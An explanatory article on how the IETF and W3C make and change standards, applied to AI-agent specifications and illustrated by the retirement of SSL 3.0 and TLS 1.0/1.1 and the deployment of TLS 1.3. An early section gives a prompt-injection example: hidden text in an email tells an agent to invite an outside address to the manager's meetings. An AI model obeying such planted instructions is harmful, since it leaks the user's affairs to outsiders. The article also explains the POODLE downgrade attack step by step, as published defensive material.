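# Governing and evolving shared security standards for AI agents

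## What agent specifications cover and how standards bodies decide

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions for a person or organisation. To be useful, it usually has to work with software that other companies run, such as mail services, calendars and other agents. Both sides then need to follow the same set of written rules, called a specification. A specification becomes a standard once a recognised body has approved it. The organisations that build products following it are its implementers.

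The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards for carrying data between machines, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for much of what browsers and web pages do. Both have spent decades changing standards that products already in use depend on. Agent specifications are far newer, and the people writing them are beginning to face the same difficulty.

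### One task, and what two companies must agree on

Suppose an office manager tells an agent to go through the morning's email and book any meetings it finds. A supplier has written to propose Thursday at three.

The agent first fetches the message from the mail service and passes the text to its model along with the manager's request. The agent's maker and the mail company must agree on how the agent proves that it acts for the manager, how much of the mailbox it may access, and how the message format marks text from an outsider.

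The supplier's email may also contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to invite an outside address to every meeting that week. The manager cannot see it, but the model receives it in the same stream of text as the manager's request and may act on it. This is prompt injection, the placing of text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Injection detection is any method that tries to recognise such text before the agent acts on it, such as a second model that scores each incoming message. If the mail company runs the detector and another company's agent receives the score, the two companies need to agree on what the score means. "Suspicious" could mean that the agent should discard the email, ask the manager, or continue without permission to send invitations. Agreeing on a label does not help with emails the detector misses.

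To book the meeting, the agent makes a tool call, a structured request to outside software. The request names the tool and fills in a title, a start time and a list of guests. The agent's maker and the calendar company must agree on the name of every field, which fields are compulsory and what an error looks like. If the agent sends "15:00" with no time zone and the calendar defaults to London time, the calendar books a manager in Melbourne for the middle of the night without reporting an error. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used specification for connecting agents to tools and data, sets a common form for such calls. A conformance test, a published test of whether a product follows a specification, could send a call without a time zone and check that the calendar rejects it.

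Finally, the agent leaves a log entry. Monitoring means recording and reviewing what agents do, while they run or afterwards. If the hidden line in the email worked, an investigator will later want to trace the strange invitation back to that email. They can do this only if the agent's log and the calendar's log use the same identifier for the request, and the agent's entry shows which message it had just read.

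In the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), an organiser of a side meeting on agents saw little need to standardise how people talk to their own agents, since each product handles that in its own way. The organiser saw a stronger case for standardising how agents communicate with tools and with other agents, because these links often cross from one organisation to another, as when a chatbot asks a restaurant-booking agent for a table. The post's open questions include how agents find one another, how a user limits what a borrowed credential reveals, and when a human has to confirm, but not prompt injection or logging.

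### How the IETF decides

The IETF has participants but no members. *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996), published as RFC 2026 in the IETF's Request for Comments (RFC) series, set out the IETF's procedure for making standards. Later RFCs have amended parts of it, but the main path is still recognisable.

A proposal begins as an Internet-Draft, a working text with no formal status, so vendors should not claim compliance with one. If no existing group covers the subject, the proposal's supporters can ask for a birds-of-a-feather session (BoF), an open meeting to find out whether enough people want to do the work. The IETF counted five BoFs and more than 100 working group and research group sessions at its July 2026 meeting in Vienna. If there is enough interest, the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), a committee of the IETF's area directors, circulates a draft charter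 for comment and decides whether to form a working group.

The working group then revises the draft, largely on a public mailing list, until its chair issues a working group last call for remaining objections. The group then recommends the text to the IESG, which announces a second Last Call to the whole IETF, during which anyone may comment. Bradner set a minimum of two weeks for this second call, or four weeks for a proposal that did not come from a working group. If the IESG approves, the text is published as an RFC.

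Approval is a weaker endorsement than outsiders tend to assume. A specification enters the standards track as a Proposed Standard, usually without having to be implemented first, and Bradner told implementers to treat it as immature. The top level, Internet Standard, requires significant implementation and successful operation. RFC 2026 also had a middle level, Draft Standard, which required two independent implementations that worked together. Salz and Bradner now treat that level as a legacy in *2026bis Update*.

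A company can also bring its own specification to the IETF. A working group may adopt it if the company gives the IETF change control, the right to decide what later versions contain.

On paper, the path to a standard can be as short as two weeks as a posted draft and two more of Last Call. The IETF's current rewrite of RFC 2026 is a better guide to the actual pace. The IETF (2025) invited comments until 8 June 2025 on a charter for a working group that would make only "narrow updates" to its process documents. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026) is a draft that would replace RFC 2026 and six later RFCs with a single text. In July 2026, the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* page listed revision 11 of that draft as still in working group last call, which comes before the IETF-wide Last Call.

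Reaching agreement takes most of the time. The IETF decides by rough consensus, which means that participants must answer objections but need not satisfy all of them, and nobody counts votes. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282; Resnick, 2014) gives the fullest account of the rule. Resnick advises chairs to ask who cannot live with choice A, and why, because this brings out technical faults, whereas "Is everyone OK with choice A?" invites complaints about taste. The group then either changes the design or explains why the fault is worth accepting. If an objector gives up from exhaustion, or two people agree to drop their objections to each other's proposals, those objections remain unanswered.

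Chairs sometimes ask for a show of hands or have each side hum. Resnick argues that neither is a vote, because there are no members and so no list of who may vote, final decisions belong on the mailing list, and counting people cannot establish whether an objection has an answer. Chairs use a hum to decide where to start the discussion. Resnick prefers humming to raised hands because hands are easy to count, and inexperienced participants then mistake the count for the result.

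Two of his imagined cases show that the principle holds even against a hundred supporters. In one, a hundred people declare a protocol ready while a few point out that it will congest the network and cannot back off. Nobody replies to them, so there is no consensus. In the other, an engineer loses an argument for an algorithm that runs especially well on one company's hardware, then gets a hundred people, mostly colleagues and some from sales and marketing, to post support. The chair asks each of them for new technical information and gets no reply. The chair may then declare rough consensus for the original design.

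If the hundred messages had settled the matter, every implementer would have had to add a new algorithm for one firm's benefit. That would be capture, in which a few participants control a specification so much that its rules serve them over other users. The defence against capture depends almost entirely on the chair's judgement, and Resnick admits that this would be about the hardest decision a chair could face. He also concedes that much IETF practice departs from his principles. RFC 7282 is an informational document and does not change any procedure.

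A participant who thinks the chair made the wrong decision can appeal, first to the chair, then to the area director, the IESG and finally the Internet Architecture Board, a separate committee. The board's ruling is final on technical merit and on whether the IETF followed its procedures. A complaint that the procedures themselves are unfair can go on to the trustees of the Internet Society. Bradner gave appellants two months to begin an appeal but deliberately set no deadline for the answer, because he valued genuine agreement above speed.

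### How the W3C decides

The W3C's members are organisations that sign a membership agreement and pay dues. Each names one representative to an Advisory Committee. Ideas often start in a community group, whose documents are not W3C standards. If an idea has enough support, the W3C's staff, known as the Team, draft a charter for a working group and submit it to the Advisory Committee.

The working group's text then moves along the Recommendation track. It begins as a Working Draft and becomes a Candidate Recommendation when the group considers it complete and wants evidence from people implementing it. Once approved, it becomes a W3C Recommendation, the consortium's name for a standard. The Process Document that took effect on 18 August 2025 removed Proposed Recommendation, a stage that used to come before final approval (W3C, 2025). Daoust (2025) explained to members in *Process 2025* that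 the Advisory Committee now reviews the Candidate Recommendation directly. The same revision added a phase for refining charters, to try to catch objections before the formal review.

W3C gives more weight to evidence from implementers than the IETF does at its entry level. The W3C Team considers whether independent products implement each feature and work together, and whether anyone besides the specification's authors has built one (W3C, 2023). These criteria are not among the changes announced in 2025.

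Consensus at the W3C means that a substantial number of participants support a decision and nobody sustains an objection. If some participants still dissent after the group has duly considered their views, the chair can record a decision anyway. The group votes only as a last resort to break a deadlock, and each organisation has one vote however many employees it has sent.

Any individual, whether or not they belong to a member organisation, can challenge a W3C decision by filing a Formal Objection. The W3C's Director used to rule on these objections, but a Council drawn from the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group now decides them. W3C members elect all of the Advisory Board except its chair, and a majority of the Technical Architecture Group. The Team first tries to mediate. Under the 2023 text, it had up to 90 days before it had to start forming a Council. The Council was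 then supposed to convene within 45 days, and had to report a delay if it had not reached a conclusion after another 45. One objection could therefore hold up a decision for about six months before anyone had to explain the wait. These deadlines were still an improvement. W3C (2023) recorded a significant backlog of objections from before August 2022, when the Team began to assume that each objection would need a Council and to process objections in parallel. The 2025 revision adjusted details of the Council procedure.

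Under W3C guidance, an objector must explain the harm and should supply evidence; saying only that something is "bad for privacy" is not enough. W3C's list of completed cases has ten entries under the formal procedure, and only one records an upheld objection. It concerned a plan to declare obsolete the Vibration API, which lets a web page make a phone vibrate.

### Why approval is only the beginning

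Compliance with either body's standards is voluntary. Bradner described the internet as working through "voluntary adherence to open protocols and procedures", and the W3C calls the final stage of its standards "Recommendation". Its Process Document governs how members take part but does not require them to build anything. A rule takes effect only when implementers ship it. If a new calendar standard requires a time zone but the largest calendar company still accepts calls without one, agent makers have little reason to change.

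Old and new products therefore remain in use together, sometimes for years. Two programs use version negotiation to agree on which version of a protocol to use. If the agent offers versions 1, 2 and 3 and the calendar supports all three, they settle on 3. Negotiation keeps older products working, but it also allows a downgrade attack, in which an attacker makes two programs settle for an older, weaker version than the newest one they both support. For example, someone who can alter the traffic deletes 2 and 3 from the agent's offer, and the programs fall back on version 1 with its known flaw.

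Equipment between the two ends can also obstruct change. For example, an office firewall designed when only version 2 existed might drop any message with another version number. The agent and the calendar may then be unable to use version 3 even though both support it. Ossification is the loss of a protocol's ability to change because deployed equipment assumes its present form. Designers can prepare for some changes through agility, the ability to replace part of a protocol without replacing the whole. If each log entry names the algorithm behind its digital signature, a company can replace a broken algorithm without changing the rest of the log format.

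Retiring an old version takes a separate decision, which does not itself switch off products that use that version. Deprecation is an official statement that a version or feature should no longer be used and may later be removed. For example, the calendar company tells developers to stop using version 1, which it may switch off next June. At the IETF, the IESG can move an outdated standard to "Historic" status after the same kind of Last Call that a new standard needs. A revised Internet Standard must go through the full process as if it were new, and Bradner allowed both versions to remain standards if existing users depend on the old one. The W3C can mark a Recommendation as superseded, obsolete or, in the most severe case, rescinded.

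### Three questions for every case

The time taken to remove a known weakness runs from when someone describes it publicly to when products in ordinary use no longer accept the weak version or feature. The date of an RFC or a Recommendation falls somewhere in between, and can be years from either end.

*What harm did changing the standard cause, and what harm did keeping it stable cause or prevent?* Removing an old version quickly can cut off customers whose equipment nobody updated. Keeping it avoids that but leaves everyone whose systems can still fall back on it open to attack.

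Formal procedures give the power to force or block a change to a chair, the IESG or a Council. In practice, that power often lies with the largest implementers, who can ship a rule before any standards body has approved it or decline to implement one that has been approved.

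## Retiring SSL 3.0, TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1

Transport Layer Security (TLS) protects traffic between browsers and websites. When a browser opens an "https" address, it and the server first exchange a few messages, called the handshake. They agree on a protocol version and a set of ciphers, the server proves its identity, and both sides derive keys that nobody else on the network knows. They then encrypt what they send and attach to each message a code that exposes any alteration.

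Netscape, an early browser company, developed Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) and released SSL 3.0 in 1996. The IETF published its successor, TLS 1.0, in January 1999, followed by TLS 1.1 in April 2006, TLS 1.2 in August 2008 and TLS 1.3 in August 2018. Browsers that supported TLS 1.2 generally kept accepting older versions in case a server supported nothing newer.

### From publication to prohibition

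*Deprecating Secure Sockets Layer Version 3.0* (Barnes, Thomson and colleagues, 2015), published as RFC 7568, is the IETF's ban on SSL 3.0. *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (Moriarty and Farrell, 2021), published as RFC 8996, banned the next two versions. The table lists those bans with the other dates, and intervals of a year or more are rounded to whole years.

| | SSL 3.0 | TLS 1.0 | TLS 1.1 |
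|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 1996 | January 1999 | April 2006 |
| First serious attack | October 2014 (POODLE) | 2011 (BEAST) | 2013 (Lucky 13) |
| Off by default in both Firefox and Chrome | January 2015 | July 2020 | July 2020 |
| IETF ban | June 2015 | March 2021 | March 2021 |
| Publication to attack | 18 years | 12 years | 7 years |
| Attack to browser removal | 3 months | 9 years | 7 years |
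| Browser removal to ban | 5 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| Attack to ban | 8 months | 10 years | 8 years |
| Publication to ban | 19 years | 22 years | 15 years |

Counting from the attack dates understates how long the retirements took. The IETF wrote TLS 1.1 partly to repair the weakness that BEAST later exploited, so that weakness was public by April 2006 at the latest. Browsers kept accepting TLS 1.0 for 14 years after that. The delay for SSL 3.0 is also longer if counted from 2004, when one of the researchers who discovered POODLE published a warning about the same family of ciphers.

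SSL 3.0 was retired within months of a working attack, while TLS 1.0 and 1.1 stayed in use for years after attacks on them, mainly because programmers could work around BEAST and Lucky 13 without changing the protocol version. They couldn't do this with POODLE, which broke SSL 3.0's block ciphers. The only alternative, the RC4 stream cipher, had known biases, and SSL 3.0 lacked the extension mechanism that TLS uses to add fixes.

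TLS 1.0 and 1.1 weakened more gradually because they lacked agility, the ability to switch algorithms. Both use SHA-1, an ageing hash function (a method of reducing data to a short fingerprint), to check the handshake, and neither lets the two sides choose a stronger hash for the server's signature. Moriarty and Farrell point out that getting a stronger hash required moving to a newer version.

### How an old version endangers users of a new one

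If a browser and a bank's server both support TLS 1.2, a proper version negotiation mostly protects them from a flaw in SSL 3.0. Both sides finish by checking a hash of the messages they exchanged, and the check fails if someone on the network has tampered with the browser's offer.

Some servers, though, cut the connection when offered TLS 1.2, instead of answering with "TLS 1.0" as they should have. Browser makers wanted to ship new versions before site owners had repaired those servers, so they programmed browsers to retry with a lower version whenever an attempt failed. The retry is a fresh handshake with a lower offer, so it passes the hash check.

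Möller (2014) announced in *This POODLE bites* on 14 October that an attacker could exploit these retries. The technical paper, *This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014), explains how to steal a login cookie, the small piece of data that keeps a user signed in to a site.

The attacker must control the victim's network, for example by running a café's Wi-Fi. They block every attempt to connect with TLS 1.0 or later until the browser falls back to SSL 3.0. They also get the browser to load a page whose script sends repeated requests to the bank. The browser includes the bank's cookie in each request, but the cookie is encrypted, so the attacker cannot read it yet.

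SSL 3.0 can encrypt data in blocks of, say, 16 bytes. To recover a block of plaintext Pᵢ, the server decrypts the ciphertext block Cᵢ and combines the result with the previous ciphertext block, using the bitwise operation XOR (written ⊕):

Pᵢ = D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁

The sender pads the last block to full length. When the padding takes up a whole block, its final byte must be 15, but the other fifteen bytes can be anything, and the code that detects alterations does not cover them. The attacker adjusts the length of the request until the padding fills the last block, Cₙ, and the first unknown byte of the cookie is the last byte of an earlier block, Cᵢ. They then replace Cₙ with a copy of Cᵢ and pass the message on.

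The server will normally accept this message only if the last byte of D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cₙ₋₁ happens to be 15, which occurs about once in 256 attempts. When it does, the attacker knows the last byte of D(Cᵢ) and can put it into the first equation:

last byte of Pᵢ = 15 ⊕ last byte of Cₙ₋₁ ⊕ last byte of Cᵢ₋₁

Both blocks on the right are visible on the network, so the attacker can compute one byte of the cookie. They then shift the request by one byte and repeat the attack to get the next one. A 16-byte cookie takes about 4,000 requests, which the script can send while the victim reads the page.

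Switching off SSL 3.0 at either end stops the attack, but in 2014 that would have cut off some sites. Google's engineers recommended using a signal in the meantime. *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (Moeller and Langley, 2015), published as RFC 7507, specifies that signal. (Moeller is the Möller of the POODLE paper.) When a browser retries with a lower version, it adds a special value to its list of ciphers. The value does not stand for any real cipher, so an old server ignores it. An updated server refuses the connection if it supports a higher version than the one offered, because the retry was unnecessary.

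The signal works only if both the client and the server have been updated, and Moeller and Langley recommended, but did not require, that clients send it. It does not help a server that supports only SSL 3.0. At a site with many machines behind one address, an updated machine might also reject a retry that an old machine had made necessary. Moeller and Langley therefore told operators to update the software on every machine before turning on the newer protocol version.

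Chrome and Google's own servers had used the signal since February 2014, eight months before POODLE became public and fourteen months before the IETF published the RFC. The retries soon became unnecessary. *TLS Fallbacks are Dead* (2016), a post on browser engineer Eric Lawrence's blog text/plain, reports that Firefox 37 and Chrome 50 had stopped retrying at lower versions, though Internet Explorer and Edge had not. Chrome's team had found that only 0.0017% of connections triggered a retry, and network faults probably caused some of those.

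For Firefox and Chrome users, this removed much of the danger of leaving TLS 1.0 switched on. To force a downgrade, an attacker now had to defeat the SHA-1 check instead of just blocking connections. Moriarty and Farrell put the work required at 2⁷⁷ operations, which is a lot of computing but less than cryptographers now consider safe.

### Four companies set a date

In mid-October 2018, Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Apple announced that they would drop TLS 1.0 and 1.1 from their browsers in early 2020. All four published figures showing how little traffic still used them. Google's *Modernizing Transport Security* (2018) reported that the two versions made up 0.5% of Chrome's HTTPS connections, and Apple's *Deprecation of Legacy TLS 1.0 and 1.1 Versions* reported less than 0.36% of Safari's. Microsoft (2018) reported less than 1% of daily connections in Edge. Mozilla's *Removing Old Versions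 of TLS* (2018) reported 0.1% for TLS 1.1 in Firefox and showed TLS 1.0 only on a chart.

Mozilla and Microsoft based their case for retirement on the age of the cryptography and the risk that a future flaw would go unrepaired. Mozilla knew of no problem in TLS 1.0 that required immediate action, and Microsoft knew of no significant vulnerability in its own up-to-date software.

Benjamin (2018), in *Intent to Deprecate*, put the plan to Chrome's developers, who usually refuse to announce a removal merely because they hope use will fall by the deadline. Rick Byers asked why this case was different from several web features that Chrome had tried and failed to remove. Adam Langley, who co-wrote RFC 7507, replied that the TLS version depends on the server's software, and most servers run one of a small number of TLS programs. An operator can often fix the problem with one update, whereas old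 web features are scattered through the code of individual pages. Daniel Bratell of Opera was less hopeful, arguing that a server without TLS 1.2 had probably gone five to ten years without a proper upgrade and that another year might not change that.

Another participant asked whether anyone had consulted the makers of Samsung's browser or the Chinese browsers QQ and 360. Langley said they were welcome to join but, as far as he knew, were not active in TLS work. He expected many of them to inherit the change from Google's code.

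The companies gave about 17 months' notice, compared with the 12 months in MCP's rule for change. In Chrome, the old versions' share of page loads fell from 0.68% in January 2019 to 0.3% a year later (Thompson, 2020, *Intent to Remove*). But Netcraft's *Browsers on track to block 850,000 TLS 1.0 sites*, published as the deadline arrived in March 2020, still found more than 850,000 websites that supported nothing newer than TLS 1.1, including sites belonging to major banks and governments.

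Many more servers accepted the old versions alongside newer ones. In February 2020, SSL Pulse, a survey of about 150,000 of the most visited sites, found that 61.5% still accepted TLS 1.0 and 71.5% accepted TLS 1.1, according to Vumetric's *These truly are the end times for TLS 1.0, 1.1* (2020). Those figures are nearly seven years old and predate both the browser removal and the IETF ban, so they are a poor guide to today's share.

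### The pandemic and the payment terminals

Firefox 74 came out on 10 March 2020 with TLS 1.0 and 1.1 disabled. Google then postponed its next Chrome release as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. In Mozilla's bug tracker entry *Remote pref override to re-enable TLS 1.0*, an engineer wrote that Google evidently would not "honour the agreement" for now, which left Firefox as the only major browser with TLS 1.0 disabled. Mozilla re-enabled it remotely on 19 March. In its *Firefox Release Notes* (2020), Mozilla gave users a different reason, access to "critical government sites" with information about the virus.

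Both reasons probably mattered. A person who needed a health notice from an old government server was at more risk from missing the notice than from someone decrypting it. If Chrome could open the page and Firefox could not, that person also had a reason to switch browsers.

Google moved its removal of the old TLS versions to Chrome 84, due in July. Microsoft's *Plan for change* (2020) aimed for the same month for the new Edge, and Mozilla disabled the old versions again on 30 June. Users could still click past the error page in Firefox and Chrome, though Google planned to remove that option in February 2022. Microsoft postponed the change for Internet Explorer several times, finally to 20 September 2022, and still let organisations turn the old versions back on.

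The payment card industry had been through a similar delay. In April 2015, the PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for businesses that handle cards, required them to stop relying on SSL and TLS 1.0 by June 2016. That December, it moved the deadline to June 2018 after what it called significant feedback from the industry (PCI Security Standards Council, 2015). Its general manager, Stephen Orfei, told Professional Security that the migration was technically simple but that "a lot of business issues surfaced" among merchants, processors and banks.

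Although the PCI Security Standards Council extended the deadline by two years, its *Migrating from SSL and Early TLS* (2016) barred new systems from relying on the old versions and still required service providers to offer a secure one by the original date of June 2016. The council let some payment terminals keep using the old versions even after 2018, provided they had current patches and avoided the weakest ciphers. Its rule was also milder than the later browser rule because it accepted TLS 1.1.

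Jeremy King, the council's international director, told eWeek that the council felt it could wait because it was not seeing criminals use these flaws to reach card data. This is some evidence that the delay did little harm, but the council could easily miss thefts that leave no trace at the merchant, and its members had just asked for more time.

Some systems had no upgrade available. Netcraft found websites still running Windows Server 2003 and old releases of Linux that never supported TLS 1.2. In the Chrome debate, Harald Alvestrand pointed out that people configure most internet-connected household devices through a browser, so a browser that refuses TLS 1.0 may lock owners out of working equipment. Moriarty and Farrell accepted that their ban would break connections to such systems. They advised operators to weigh the security risk against the risks of an upgrade when deciding how quickly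 to comply.

### Was the IETF slow, or could it only confirm?

The IETF was slow to ban TLS 1.0 and 1.1, doing so more than twelve years after it published TLS 1.2. In October 2018, Microsoft expected the ban before the end of that year, but the IETF didn't issue it until March 2021.

Banning TLS 1.0 and 1.1 earlier would have achieved little. Firefox did not adopt TLS 1.2 until 2014, the last major browser to do so. If the IETF had banned all older versions when the BEAST attack appeared in 2011, Firefox would have had no permitted version left. The IETF advised against TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in 2015, in RFC 7525, and its 2021 ban changed "SHOULD NOT" to "MUST NOT". When browser makers were ready to drop SSL 3.0, the IETF banned it eight months after an attack was published.

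The order of events better fits the idea that the IETF confirmed what the makers of a few large clients had already decided. Firefox and Chrome switched off each of the three versions months before the IETF banned it. Of the four people who wrote the SSL 3.0 ban, two worked at Mozilla and one at Google. Netcraft argued that browser makers have a power over websites that security standards bodies lack, because a site that ignores the browser makers' rules stops working for its visitors.

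The IETF's TLS working group had adopted a draft of the ban before the 2018 announcements, and Google, Mozilla and Microsoft all cited the IETF's position in support of their plans. The ban also covered software that browser makers do not control. Moriarty and Farrell amended more than 80 other RFCs, including those for internet telephony and reading email, so that none still allowed the old versions. They expected developers to use the ban as an extra argument for dropping old code.

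The browser makers also had a limited ability to retire old protocol versions. They set a removal date only once those versions carried less than 1% of their traffic, and after Google postponed its removal, Mozilla reversed one it had shipped nine days earlier.

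## How TLS 1.3 got through networks that rejected new versions

Introducing a new version of TLS was almost as hard as removing the old ones. TLS 1.3 dropped the older ciphers, encrypted more of the handshake and cut a round trip from the start of each connection. By mid-2016 its designers had written 15 drafts and considered version negotiation mostly settled, but the IETF didn't publish the standard until August 2018, as RFC 8446 (Rescorla, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*).

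Google's David Benjamin, who worked on TLS for Chrome, wrote in *Intent to Implement and Ship* (2018) that TLS 1.3 would have shipped two years earlier if Chrome had not insisted on keeping its protection against downgrade attacks. Most of the delay came from servers and network equipment that dropped connections using the new version, though the drafts also changed in smaller ways during that time.

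### Servers that disconnected

In older versions of TLS, the browser starts a connection by sending a two-byte number for the highest version it supports. The numbering continues from SSL 3.0, so TLS 1.0 is 3.1, TLS 1.2 is 3.3 and TLS 1.3 was going to be 3.4. A server that supports nothing newer than TLS 1.2 should reply to 3.4 with 3.3, and the two sides then use TLS 1.2.

Some servers disconnected when browsers offered TLS 1.3, just as others had when browsers first offered TLS 1.2. In *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet*, Nick Sullivan of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, put the failure rate above 3% in many scans. He pointed out that a mistake in version negotiation has no effect until a newer version exists. A programmer could test a server against every browser in use and miss the mistake, because no browser offered a version newer than the server's own. By the time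 one did, the faulty code was running on machines that might go years without an update. This problem is called ossification, and Adam Langley compared it to a door hinge that rusts because nobody opens the door.

Sullivan's 2016 slides, *TLS1.3*, list Chrome's choices: break those sites, bring back the retries at lower versions that had made POODLE so dangerous, or lobby the IETF to change the negotiation. Benjamin proposed a change, which draft 16 adopted. The browser would keep its old version field at 3.3 permanently and list the versions it really supported in an extension called supported_versions. Extensions are optional, numbered fields, and most servers already ignored those they did not support. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, reported no further trouble of this kind on Chrome's beta channel in 2017.

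### Field trials and the devices in between

The connection also passes through middleboxes, which are devices or programs between the browser and the server. A middlebox might be an office firewall that decrypts traffic to inspect it, or a filter that blocks banned sites by reading the site's name. Draft 16 had fixed the browser's first message, but middleboxes also read the server's reply, which TLS 1.3 had changed too.

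Benjamin's *Intent to Ship* (2016) set out the plan for Chrome's trial. Google would turn on a draft of TLS 1.3 for some users, keep others on TLS 1.2 as a control group and compare their error rates as the release moved towards the general public. Chrome and Firefox began trials in February 2017, using draft 18. For some users, TLS 1.3 failed on every website while TLS 1.2 worked, which suggested that equipment on their own networks was the cause, and Google withdrew the draft from Chrome.

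Google's engineers then added several variants of TLS 1.3 to BoringSSL, the company's TLS library, that differed only in how messages were encoded. Slides for a July 2017 IETF meeting list two opposite ideas: making TLS 1.3 look less like TLS 1.2, so that middleboxes might leave it alone, and making it look more like TLS 1.2. *Update on TLS 1.3 Middlebox Issues* (Rescorla, 2017) reports that by October the second approach had cut Chrome's added failures from about 3.4% of connections to about 1%. Google's and Facebook's results for the first approach contradicted each other.

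Mozilla ran a more tightly controlled test. Each copy of Firefox tried every variant five times against the same web address, in shuffled order. A variant counted as failed only if all five attempts failed, so temporary network faults had little effect. *Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment* (Rescorla, 2017) reported results from 160,809 users of Firefox Beta. Rescorla limited the sample to browsers set to US English because some other locales had very high rates of Gmail blocking. *More compatibility measurement results* (Rescorla, 2017) added results from 37,430 users of Firefox Nightly, the daily test build, which connected to a Facebook server.

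| Trial | Variant | TLS 1.2 failures | Variant failures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, early 2017 | Draft 18 | 1.7% | 7.7% | Chromium |
| Firefox, early 2017 | Draft 18 | 2.2% | 3.9% | Sullivan |
| Chrome 63 beta, late 2017 | Resembling TLS 1.2 | 1.4% | 1.2% | Chromium |
| Firefox Beta, November–December 2017 | Draft 18 | 1.58% | 2.91% | Rescorla |
| Firefox Beta, November–December 2017 | Draft 18, resembling TLS 1.2 | 1.58% | 1.63% | Rescorla |
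| Firefox Nightly, December 2017 | Draft 22 | 4.85% | 5.02% | Rescorla |
| Firefox Nightly, December 2017 | Draft 22 in compatibility mode | 4.85% | 4.81% | Rescorla |

The size of the original problem remains uncertain. Draft 18 raised the failure rate by six percentage points in Chrome but by less than two in Firefox, and Facebook's early tests found hardly any increase. The companies measured different populations in different ways. The evidence for the remedy is more consistent, because in the Firefox Beta trial the variant resembling TLS 1.2 did not fail significantly more often than TLS 1.2.

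The Nightly trial is weaker evidence. Draft 22 already contained part of the remedy, and compatibility mode added the rest. None of the differences between the three Nightly results was statistically significant, so that trial alone does not show that compatibility mode was needed.

### Making the new handshake resemble the old one

The successful variants developed an idea from Kyle Nekritz of Facebook, which was to make a TLS 1.3 connection look to a middlebox like a browser resuming an earlier TLS 1.2 session. This disguise is used in compatibility mode. As Cloudflare explained, a server resuming a session does not send its certificate in readable form, so a middlebox should not reject the connection because TLS 1.3 encrypts the certificate.

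1. The browser puts 3.3 in the old version field and lists 3.4 and 3.3 in supported_versions. It also makes up a 32-byte session ID, although there is no earlier session to resume.
2. The server answers with 3.3 in its own old version field, copies the session ID back and puts its real choice, 3.4, in an extension.
3. Each side sends a ChangeCipherSpec message, which in TLS 1.2 announced that encryption was about to start. In TLS 1.3 the receiver discards it, but most middleboxes stop trying to read the handshake after they see it.
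4. The two sides finish the real TLS 1.3 handshake under encryption.

Rescorla called an early form of these changes "a bit annoying but basically superficial", since they did not change the cryptography. An objector on the working group's mailing list thought that it was good enough for more than 90% of connections to succeed, and that the makers of faulty devices should be the ones to adapt. Chrome's engineers replied that browsers would then have to restore the insecure retries, and that administrators had little reason to update a device that seemed to work.

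The working group met in Singapore in November 2017. *Minutes IETF100* (Salz, 2017) records strong consensus, by hum, for the changes and for leaving compatibility mode optional. The chairs wanted Mozilla to confirm Google's numbers before the draft went further, and the Firefox Beta trial did so within three weeks. Although anyone could join the hum, only a few companies could supply the evidence, because a trial of this kind needs a widely used browser or app and a busy server that supports the draft. Google and Facebook had both, while Mozilla tested against other companies' servers.

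### What remained afterwards

Google turned the new version on for 95% of users who had updated to Chrome 63. *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome* (Benjamin, 2017) then named some of the products that still failed. One was Cisco's Firepower firewall, in a mode that decrypts and re-encrypts traffic. It forwarded TLS extensions it did not support from the browser to the server, so the server replied in a version the firewall could not use.

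Firepower also interfered with a new defence against downgrade attacks. When a server that supports TLS 1.3 uses TLS 1.2 instead, it must end the random number in its reply with eight fixed bytes, seven of which spell DOWNGRD. A TLS 1.3 browser that receives those bytes should disconnect, because both sides support the newer version. In some configurations, Firepower copied the server's random number instead of generating its own, so the browser received the warning bytes even when there was no attack.

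Benjamin told Cisco about this in December 2017, and Cisco planned to release a fix in August 2018, which customers would probably have to install themselves. Chromium's *TLS 1.3* page records that Chrome 70 therefore shipped the final version without enforcing the check. Google later turned it on for ordinary website certificates but exempted those issued by private authorities, which inspecting proxies use. In *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, Benjamin (2019) proposed ending that exemption, which affected 0.02% of connections to servers known to support TLS 1.3. He then postponed the change because Google's test instructions for administrators did not work. Chrome still had TLS 1.2's older handshake check, so the loss of protection was partial, but it lasted for months after almost everyone's equipment could have handled the full version.

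Imitating TLS 1.2 also left permanent clutter in TLS 1.3. RFC 9846, Rescorla's 2026 revision of the specification, still includes a version field that must always contain 3.3, a compression field that must always be zero and rules for the made-up session ID. When a server needs the browser to repeat its first message with different key material, it disguises the request as an ordinary reply and puts a fixed value in the field that normally holds a random number. Every encrypted record begins with three bytes, a type and a version, that carry no information because they never change. Programmers have to implement all this correctly, and reviewers have to check it, because some devices misread TLS 1.2, which dates from 2008.

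QUIC, a newer transport protocol that uses the TLS 1.3 handshake inside its own packets, also ran into ossification, but it did not need to imitate TLS 1.2. Martin Thomson's *Prohibit TLS 1.3 middlebox compatibility mode* (2020) proposed text to bar this workaround in QUIC.

### Sending values that mean nothing

The designers also wanted to make sure that the parts of TLS that could still change stayed changeable. *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020), published as RFC 8701, reserves a set of meaningless values for this purpose. Browsers can mix them into their lists of versions, ciphers and extensions, and a correct server ignores them.

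Suppose a browser supports TLS 1.3 and TLS 1.2. In hexadecimal, their numbers are 0x0304 and 0x0303. The browser sends this list:

0x3A3A, 0x0304, 0x0303

The first value, 0x3A3A, is reserved, so no real version will ever use it. A correct server finds no match for it among the versions it supports, skips it and chooses 0x0304. A faulty server reports an error as soon as it reaches an unfamiliar number, and the connection fails.

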